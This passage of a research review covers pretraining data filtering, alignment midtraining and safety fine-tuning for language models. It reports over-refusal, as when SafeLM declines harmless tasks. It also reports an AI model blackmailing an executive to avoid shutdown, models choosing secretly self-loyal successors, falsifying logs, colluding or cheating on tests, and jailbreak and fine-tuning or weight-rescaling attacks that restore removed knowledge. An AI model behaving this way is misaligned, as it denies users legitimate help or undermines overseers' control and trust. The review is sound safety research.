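*Beyond Safe Data* also gives a reason why filtering might fail even with a perfect filter. The researchers invented a medical world of 10,000 drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some of them dangerous. They counted as safe any statement that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but counted as unsafe any answer to a request for a drug that would cause it. They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the text.

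One version left out every passage that started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug that causes it. The model could still work backwards from descriptions of drugs' side effects. It named a correct drug for 30.6% of harmful requests when the researchers supplied the start of an answer, and for 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. Rewriting the dangerous passages with warnings instead led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%, unsurprisingly, since the warnings still contained the facts. Reflections on the filtered text reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%.

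Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that loss was inevitable, because some of those questions were about dangerous side effects, which had been removed from the model's training data.

These results are mainly about what the models know. After fine-tuning, all the models refused direct harmful requests, and the attacks showed what they could say once their refusals failed. Court records could work the same way as the side-effect descriptions. A judgment that explains how a fake charity deceived its donors could help a model answer a request for ways to deceive donors, even if the training text contained no instructions. Filtering out manuals while keeping crime reporting would therefore leave much of the knowledge in place.

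### Why the starting figures differ

The standard base model had an attack success rate of 44% in one paper and 9.89% in the other, although both teams used the same 1.7-billion-parameter design and the same set of unfinished harmful documents. The second model had one-sixth as much pretraining, all of it on FineWeb-Edu, so it may simply have been worse at continuing a harmful document in a usable way.

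The judges differ too. Maini and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if the harmful behaviour was clear and more than minimal, while the main judge in *Beyond Safe Data* also counted vague answers and any sign of willingness to comply. A broader definition should raise the ASR, so the low starting figure is more surprising if *Beyond Safe Data* also used this judge for its base models.

The assistants also differ because one team fine-tuned on UltraChat and the other on a selection from Tülu 3, though both included safety examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Figures from the same group may not match either. A model trained on all the rewritten and added text answered 33.3% of trivia questions in the original paper, while the corresponding model in the timing study answered 12.7%.

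An ordinary model at 9.89% is therefore not necessarily safer than a safety-pretrained one at 11%. Within each paper, the treated base model's rate was between a tenth and a third of the standard model's.

### Does safety pretraining cause over-refusal?

A model trained on so many refusals might also decline harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. They chart the results and conclude that safety pretraining maintained or improved helpfulness, but in the paper's introduction they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

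*Beyond Safe Data* describes SafeLM's over-refusal as severe. SafeLM declined to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. It also declined to write an advertisement for nappies in a structured data format, explaining that it could not promote products for children. The researchers tested three models on 300 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer.

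| Model | Helpful answers, AlpacaEval (%) | Preferred to an older model's answer, AlpacaEval (%) | Instructions followed, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| SafeLM | 88.7 | 38.0 | 13.1 |
| With reflections | 96.0 | 22.3 | 28.1 |

SafeLM gave helpful answers to 15 fewer of the 300 requests than the standard model did. That loss matters because these were ordinary requests, but "severe" seems too strong a word for it. SafeLM's answers also beat the older model's more often. The IFEval result is much worse, and the researchers attribute it to over-refusal too. Both of their examples combine a task with a rule about the answer's form, so SafeLM may refuse such requests unusually often. Its different fine-tuning examples may also have made it worse at following those rules when it does answer.

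The same difference in fine-tuning makes it hard to attribute SafeLM's refusals to its pretraining. Sam and colleagues offer a better comparison because they fine-tuned all their models the same way. On ordinary AlpacaEval-style requests, models that received safety lessons from the start or after 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often than those that received them later or not at all. With SafeBeam, early lessons led to somewhat more over-refusal, though the answers the models did give were more often helpful. The rewritten pages and refusal dialogues therefore do not seem to cause much over-refusal by themselves, at least on ordinary requests, but using the warning tags to steer a model's answers does increase it.

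## Removing dangerous technical knowledge from pretraining

Maini and colleagues rewrote pages and added refusals so that a model would decline harmful requests. Other researchers have tried to keep dangerous technical knowledge out of a model, so that it can offer little help even if it agrees to. Such a model might willingly explain how to make a virus more infectious but get the biology wrong. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals, but teaching it a missing subject takes suitable text and probably more training.

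### A filter for one subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this with biology knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text that included many scientific papers.

Their filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from 15,231 research papers on biothreat topics. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier trained to distinguish biothreat papers from ordinary biology and general text. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. For the strongest filter, the team skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which removed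 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. They then repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Most of the deleted text was probably harmless. When set to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be relevant, the classifier removed just 0.94% of the pretraining text. A more cautious setting deleted a news report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats the difficulty of labelling so much text accurately as the main weakness of filtering. It favours confining unwanted knowledge to a chosen part of the model during training, then removing that part. This can work even if the labels miss half of the harmful examples.

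The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* covered virology and related biology, and the team gave its classifier texts on offensive hacking as examples of what to keep. Hate speech, fraud guides and smuggling advice stayed in the training data unless they contained two of the listed terms. The study therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a developer removes everything harmful. Later papers sometimes describe it as if it had removed harmful text in general. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, list it beside the work of Maini's and Korbak's teams as an example of "filtering harmful data out of pretraining", and Sam and colleagues compare it with training on safe pages alone.

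### What the filtered models knew

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, the model never saw the options together, and the researchers compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

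| Test | Unfiltered model (%) | Strongest filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 |

On the second test, the filtered model did no better than chance. On the first, it kept some of its advantage over guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

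accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, k fell from 24% to 14%. Some of the remaining 14% may come from ruling out implausible options, which a model can do without knowing the biology.

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, and little or nothing on the other three tests. Another version, which used the classifier during midtraining, had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that gain came from one test of predicting a passage's last word.

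### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers about biothreat topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one of the team's comparisons, which also included attacks on a model's activations. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes harmful material. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

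The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could train for longer. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create and real weapons information would be even harder to collect.

Rosati and colleagues argue that the resistance is an artefact of how the model's weights are written down. Part of a language model works by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves each product the same:

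(8q) × (k / 8) = q × k

The model's answers therefore don't change, but each step of further training now changes the model by a different amount. The team tried this on the released *Deep Ignorance* models, fine-tuning each for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on unseen questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
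| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling took one pass over the weights and needed no extra data. It closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on unseen ones. It also made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. An attacker can reduce the number of steps an attack takes with almost no extra work, so a high step count is evidently a poor guarantee of safety.

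Filtering may still have had an effect, however. A model can memorise the training questions, so the unseen ones are a better test of knowledge, and the faster filtered model was still six points behind on those. That gap is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, and the rates for the filtered models varied by about five points between runs. Also, only the filtered model in the main comparison was tuned for fast learning.

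### When the prompt supplies the information

Filtering can't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

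An assistant that can search the web might look up information that was removed from its training data. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search, which limits how much the assistant adds. The assistant could still save the user the work of understanding a difficult paper.

This limit is useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company could leave dangerous biology out of the model and let approved researchers use the model to consult a separate database. Rathi and Radford suggest something similar, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that most of filtering's effect appears early in training, so a developer could add the missing subject back without restarting training, though an attacker would still find this expensive.

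### Anthropic's experiment on weapons text

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested a filter for a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents.

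With the filter set at the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

This is the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic reports, or 2.9 percentage points in absolute terms. By the formula above, the unfiltered model had learned only about 12% of the answers, and the filtered model about 8%. At that threshold, there was no significant drop on any of the tests of useful abilities (prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge), although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

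The team had compared six ways of detecting weapons text. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules, which had an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and did the filtering alone. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, the filter stopped working and accuracy on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect the problem was their test documents, which were all written by an AI model and differ from real web pages. A filter's score on artificial examples may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will work in pretraining.

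The experiment did not include further training on harmful text, so it is unknown how long the reduction would last. Chen and colleagues do not disclose the size of their models. O'Brien and colleagues' filter had a larger effect on multiple-choice accuracy, but the two teams used different questions, models and amounts of filtering, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

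A long magazine article may contain one paragraph of dangerous detail. A document filter has to delete the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while keeping biology, the field closest to it.

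The researchers first labelled tokens in a sample of 128,000 documents, using a sparse autoencoder to find those that activated medical features. Neighbouring tokens could also get the label, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count as medical. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score the rest of the corpus. The method has two versions. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder in the input.

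Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to biology ability. The difference grew with model size. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation, since the models, according to the paper, span only two orders of magnitude in computing power and 7,000 is nearly four. The figure also measures how well the model predicts medical text, a task that the method directly prevents it from being trained on.

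Other tests confirmed that the knowledge was largely missing. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They scored slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about the same on other subjects. On common health questions, answers from a model trained with token filtering scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model's.

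Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. Of the three forms of filtering, only removal made refusal easier to teach. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary requests hardly more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model did. The model trained on filtered documents did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

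The researchers suggest that medical words are unfamiliar to a model trained with removal, so it can refuse correctly just by detecting unfamiliar words. This fits another result, in which the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions about one branch of medicine and refuse those about another.

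Attackers can restore some of what filtering removes, and by one measure they can do so quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fine-tuned filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took for models with about 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
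| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

Suppression uses some of the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step trains the model to assign lower probability to medical text. This multiplied the attacker's work by 20 with little loss of general ability. The advantage over filtering alone was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may be larger still in commercial-size models.

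A document-filtered model recovered here after 100,000 tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted about 300 million. This study measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which can improve with little text as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions, and a question about a particular virus requires the fact itself. The size of the models and the subject also differed, but the number of tokens that filtering resists means little unless the test is specified.

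### Why knowledge and willingness respond differently

*Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with evidence that models benefit from seeing some harmful text. Maini and colleagues' model trained on only the safest pages relapsed more than one trained on raw data, and Li and colleagues found that training on 4chan posts made a model easier to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these findings apply to what they call propensities, such as a toxic tone or attempted compliance with harmful requests. Unlike propensities, technical knowledge depends on precise information, which comes from a small subset of the training documents.

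Removing dangerous documents from pretraining data can keep a model from learning specific facts, but it doesn't remove the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Suppose only 40 papers report which mutation lets a certain virus spread through the air. A model trained without them can't state the mutation unless it can work it out from other biology. But it can still learn to answer "how do I" questions from recipes, repair manuals and programming forums, and it will try to answer a question about the virus in the same way.

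To test their explanation, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the model only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much more vulnerable to prompts that begin with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. Circuit breaking protected both models better than filtering did.

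This supports the distinction but doesn't test it on its own, because the two filters differed in breadth as well as purpose, and the judge scored both whether an answer attempted to comply and whether it would succeed. The team didn't turn its biology models into chat assistants, so nobody knows whether removing virology papers made them more or less willing to help. A better test would measure willingness and knowledge separately in the same filtered model. Rathi and Radford came closest to this when they found that a model that had lost its medical knowledge could still learn to refuse.

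The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The word "broad" could mislead, because biothreat research is easier to filter than crime even though it is a far smaller category. Its text is recognisable and its facts rarely appear elsewhere.

### Which criminal know-how could a filter remove?

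No study here has filtered out knowledge of crime in general, but by the same reasoning, filtering should work best on know-how that appears in few documents and that a model can't reconstruct from ordinary text.

| Request for help with | Where the know-how appears | Likely effect of filtering on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pathogen more dangerous | Specialist research papers | Large |
| Producing a chemical weapon | Specialist chemistry, a few manuals | Large, but general chemistry would remain |
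| Copying a banknote's security features | A small number of technical documents | Possibly large |
| Breaking into a particular computer system | Security research, code, advice for defenders | Partial |
| Laundering money | Court judgments, news, training for bank staff | Small |
| Running a fake charity | News, judgments, ordinary fundraising advice | Very small |
| Writing a threatening letter | Everyday language | None |

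Vocabulary is one reason for the difference. The names of virus strains and laboratory techniques make a useful blocklist because they are rare in other writing. A fraud guide uses words such as "donation", "invoice" and "account", which also appear on millions of honest pages. The advertisement for cannabis sweets that passed every pretraining filter in Stranisci and colleagues' audit consists of product names, a dose and the words "for sale". A classifier could learn to spot drug advertisements, but removing them would not remove the knowledge of how to sell something.

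The larger problem is that common crimes combine ordinary skills. To run a fake charity, someone needs to write a moving appeal, set up a website and know how donors check whether a charity is real. A useful assistant needs the same skills for legitimate work, and it would still have them if every fraud manual were deleted from the training data. Also deleting every court judgment and news report about fraud would mainly make the model worse at explaining or detecting it.

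Filtering pretraining data can only partly limit a model's ability to help with computer crime. Defenders publish many of the details that attackers need, and much of the rest is general programming skill. A filter might remove knowledge of one old vulnerability, but it could not remove the ability to look for new ones without making the model bad at programming.

Reflection AI plans to detect individual harms, which should work far better for weapons than for fraud or threats. Even a perfect weapons filter might barely change a model's attack success rate, because many prompts in the standard tests need no rare knowledge, such as the JailbreakBench request for a fake charity's business plan. For the few prompts that do need it, the rate would fall only if the judge required a usable answer.

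## Training on documents about how AI systems behave

Web text about AI systems includes news about chatbots, research on AI safety, and novels and films in which a computer turns on its makers. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, which Alex Turner set out in 2025, is that a model learns from such text how people expect an AI to act, then acts that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Misalignment here means acting against the developers' intentions, such as by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

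Text about human crime should work differently from text about AI systems. A court report on charity fraud may teach a model how the fraud worked, but its characters are people, so it doesn't show how an AI assistant would respond to a request for help with a similar scheme. A story about a ship's computer that lies to its crew contains no criminal know-how, but its main character is an AI, which is the role the model will later play. The hypothesis is therefore about a model's willingness rather than its knowledge. It also mostly concerns what an AI does on its own initiative, rather than whether it helps a user commit a crime.

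The science-fiction scene about Hal that topped Grosse and colleagues' ranking already fitted the hypothesis, but retraining provides a stronger test.

### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, and only the material about AI differed between them.

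The team trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove documents about AI. The list covered AI companies, fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "large language models". It also caught any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced with repeats of other text. A report of a burglary would normally have stayed in, because the list did not target human crime.

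The other two models trained on ordinary text plus documents that language models had written for the experiment, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. Each document described an AI facing a high-stakes choice and explained why it chose as it did. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The added documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

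The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model chose the misaligned option. The post-trained models had received supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and their system prompt described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
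|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

The base models mostly behaved as the hypothesis predicts, but bad examples had a fairly small effect, and none on the textbook questions. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position. Because the team averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always picked the first one would score 50%, so a little of the ordinary model's 45% may reflect position rather than preference.

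After post-training, the model trained on the bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts. Timing seems to matter a lot. When the bad examples appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the very end of the base model's training, the base model chose the misaligned option on 73.5% of article questions, and the post-trained model still did so on 42.6%.

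Adding good examples only at the end gave a rate of 9.4% after post-training, almost the same as adding about ten times as many throughout. The improvement persisted after further training on quiz questions and Python code, but the examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers.

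### Why good examples helped more than filtering

In the base models, filtering lowered the misalignment rate on article questions by 14 points, and training on good examples lowered it by 36 points. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents show an AI considering a harmful act and rejecting it, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about an AI in a high-stakes situation. Maini and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why training on only the safest pages worked poorly.

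The comparison favours the good examples because the team wrote them for scenarios in the test, an advantage the filter didn't have. The textbook questions only reduce this problem, since they cover the same field in the same two-option format.

A side experiment suggests that it mattered how closely the documents matched the test. The team added cheerful AI characters to old novels, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, and used the results for midtraining. These stories lowered misalignment far less than the targeted documents did. Novels contain less about AI conduct per page because much of their text is plot and scenery, and a model of this size may also struggle to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about its successor.

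On the article questions, filtering out stories about evil computers helped little once the training data included good examples. After post-training, a model with both treatments had a misalignment rate of 7.3%, compared with 9.3% for good examples alone. Adding the good examples modestly lowered average scores on seven ability tests, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

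OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a partial replication with a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues' collection, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number of bad documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. They received no safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

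Of the three models, the copy trained on good documents did best on the original multiple-choice questions and the copy trained on bad ones did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models scored much better than Tice and colleagues' models had.

The pattern did not hold across seven chat tests. On five of them, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. The copy trained on good documents did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the copy trained on bad documents did better on a set of difficult decisions about human well-being. Both copies matched or beat the one with no extra documents on every chat test, so training on documents about misalignment may have helped regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

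Tests of the models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, showed no consistent effect either. Some tests gave the model a chance to break rules in secret, and others set coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on good documents did best on tests of whether models would falsify logs or collude with other agents, but worst on a test that involved checking a long document. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

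OpenAI tentatively explains the good scores after training on bad documents by suggesting that both kinds of document make misalignment more prominent. This may help a model learn good conduct from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. The documents might also have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested, which would raise scores without improving behaviour elsewhere.

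The company tried only one kind of document at one point in training, and suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tice and colleagues got large effects from 500 million tokens, so the smaller quantity can explain the company's weaker result only if larger models need much more data. The lack of safety training is a more important difference. The experiment isolates the documents' effect but doesn't show what they would add to a normal assistant's training.

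### Documents about a model's constitution

Anthropic believes that fiction about AI contributed to a failure in one of its models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email. The model discovered that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes behaved as badly in such fictional dilemmas.

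Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as mainly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The researchers themselves say the model "most likely" learned the behaviour from science fiction.

Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment. *Teaching Claude why*, the company's summary for general readers, reports more success with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. These improved alignment even though they did not resemble the tests. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that stories about AIs behaving badly caused the blackmail.

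Stories therefore seem to have helped Claude more than they helped Tice and colleagues' models. Claude is far more capable, which may make it better at applying a story's lesson to a new situation, and the stories were also different.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, called model spec midtraining, which trains a model on synthetic documents that discuss its spec, a written description of how it should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misconduct like blackmail.

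In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can undo such effects. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crews. They trained a copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter would select.

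When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the same fine-tuning, a copy trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples didn't establish which should take priority, so the difference evidently came from the documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. The share of decisions that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. But in conversation the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

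Real fine-tuning data can contain contradictions of this kind, like the apparently mislabelled pairs that Xiao and Aranguri found in Olmo 2's preference data.

Models followed rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples only some of the time. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had not been trained on documents about the charter. In another model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduced the documents' effect from 34 percentage points to 8. Most of these results come from single training runs in an artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. They also cite a study of constitutional midtraining by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), which found benefits in several settings but weaker ones when the model had to resist active pressure.

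### An assistant's comments on harmful pages

The documents in these experiments are about AI and have little to do with crime. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) combined the two subjects by having an AI character comment on ordinary web pages, including harmful ones.

A language model read part of a page along with a constitution, then wrote a short first-person reflection in the voice of a character. For example, partway through a page about running a fake charity, the character might object that the scheme abuses donors' trust and cite the relevant article of the constitution. The team inserted the reflection into the page after a special marker and trained a model on both. In post-training, they put the same marker before the assistant's replies to encourage the model to treat the character and the assistant as one.

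The team added reflections to every page that Maini and colleagues' classifier gave a harm score of 3 or more. They added them to an equal amount of harmless text too, so that the character would not appear only beside harmful material. About 10% of documents received a reflection. Many of the pages classed as harmful were probably mild, since Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed the classifier's highest score for only about 3% of the pages that had received it.

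The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on reflections throughout pretraining, some only in midtraining, and some at both stages. For comparison, an ordinary model trained without reflections, and a "filtered" one received the harmful pages as input but was not trained to predict them. All then had the same fine-tuning on answers written to match the character.

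### Misconduct and harmful requests

Minder and colleagues measured the AI's own conduct separately from its response to harmful requests, and the timing of the reflections affected them differently.

Two-option moral dilemmas tested the AI's own conduct. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a drug trial and can either report them or hide them to keep a life-saving drug available. Including reflections throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices by 18 percentage points compared with the ordinary model. Including them only in midtraining brought no improvement. In smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, even reflections throughout pretraining lowered the rate by only about 2 points.

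A difference in the training documents may explain why Tice and colleagues succeeded with late training here. Their documents covered the scenarios in their test, or similar ones, while none of the reflections were written for these dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a small model how an AI should act in particular situations, while broader values may take longer to learn. Anthropic's results suggest that this is not a general rule.

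For harmful requests, the team used eight tests, ranging from plain requests to jailbreaks that another AI model repeatedly refined. All the models with reflections had lower attack success rates than the ordinary and filtered models. On these tests, adding reflections only during midtraining worked at least as well as adding them throughout pretraining. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protects refusals best when it comes last.

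Refusals were also easier to undo than values. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the models' activations, or changed the marker before the assistant's reply, resistance to jailbreaks dropped sharply in every model. It dropped most in the models trained on reflections, but those trained on reflections from the start still made the best choices in the dilemmas.

Further training on chemistry lessons had a similar effect. The attack success rate on plain JailbreakBench requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Reflections from the start of pretraining did not clearly protect against this increase. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 lessons kept the rate at about 2%.

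The other experiments provide much less evidence about harmful requests. Tice and colleagues' questions are about the AI's own choices, but their safety fine-tuning was mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests. They blame this mismatch for a small rise in misalignment after post-training in the model trained on good examples (from 9.2% to 13.2% without a system prompt). The OpenAI chat test closest to measuring harmful compliance checked whether answers followed the company's published rules for its models, and the good and bad documents led to similar scores.

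The gains from reflections do not seem to come from refusing requests indiscriminately. The 1.7-billion-parameter versions refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless requests, while Maini and colleagues' SafeLM refused 33.2%. When Minder and colleagues applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model, the figure fell to 17.3%, though its attack success rate rose. About half of SafeLM's over-refusal therefore came from its fine-tuning examples rather than its pretraining.

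Further variations at this size suggest that the harmful pages themselves were useful. Reflections on both harmful and harmless pages worked better than reflections on either kind alone. A model that read the harmful pages but learned to predict only the reflections on them followed the constitution hardly better than the ordinary model. Reflections in the third person did no better on that test, so the model seems to have learned more from an assistant's own voice than from a description of its views.

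## Choosing the examples used in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples than pretraining takes web pages, so a developer can choose, check and rewrite them.

### Building a set of safety examples

A fine-tuning set with only harmful prompts and refusals gives a model no examples of prompts it should answer. If every training prompt with the word "eliminate" is paired with a refusal, the model may also refuse to explain how to eliminate bacteria from raw sushi. Developers therefore add helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful.

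*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) presents WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts and answers written by AI models. It contains four kinds of example.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Source of the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, covering 13 categories of risk | Detailed refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4, using alarming words or sensitive topics | Helpful answer |
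| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | Plain harmful prompts rewritten as jailbreaks | Refusal written for the plain version |
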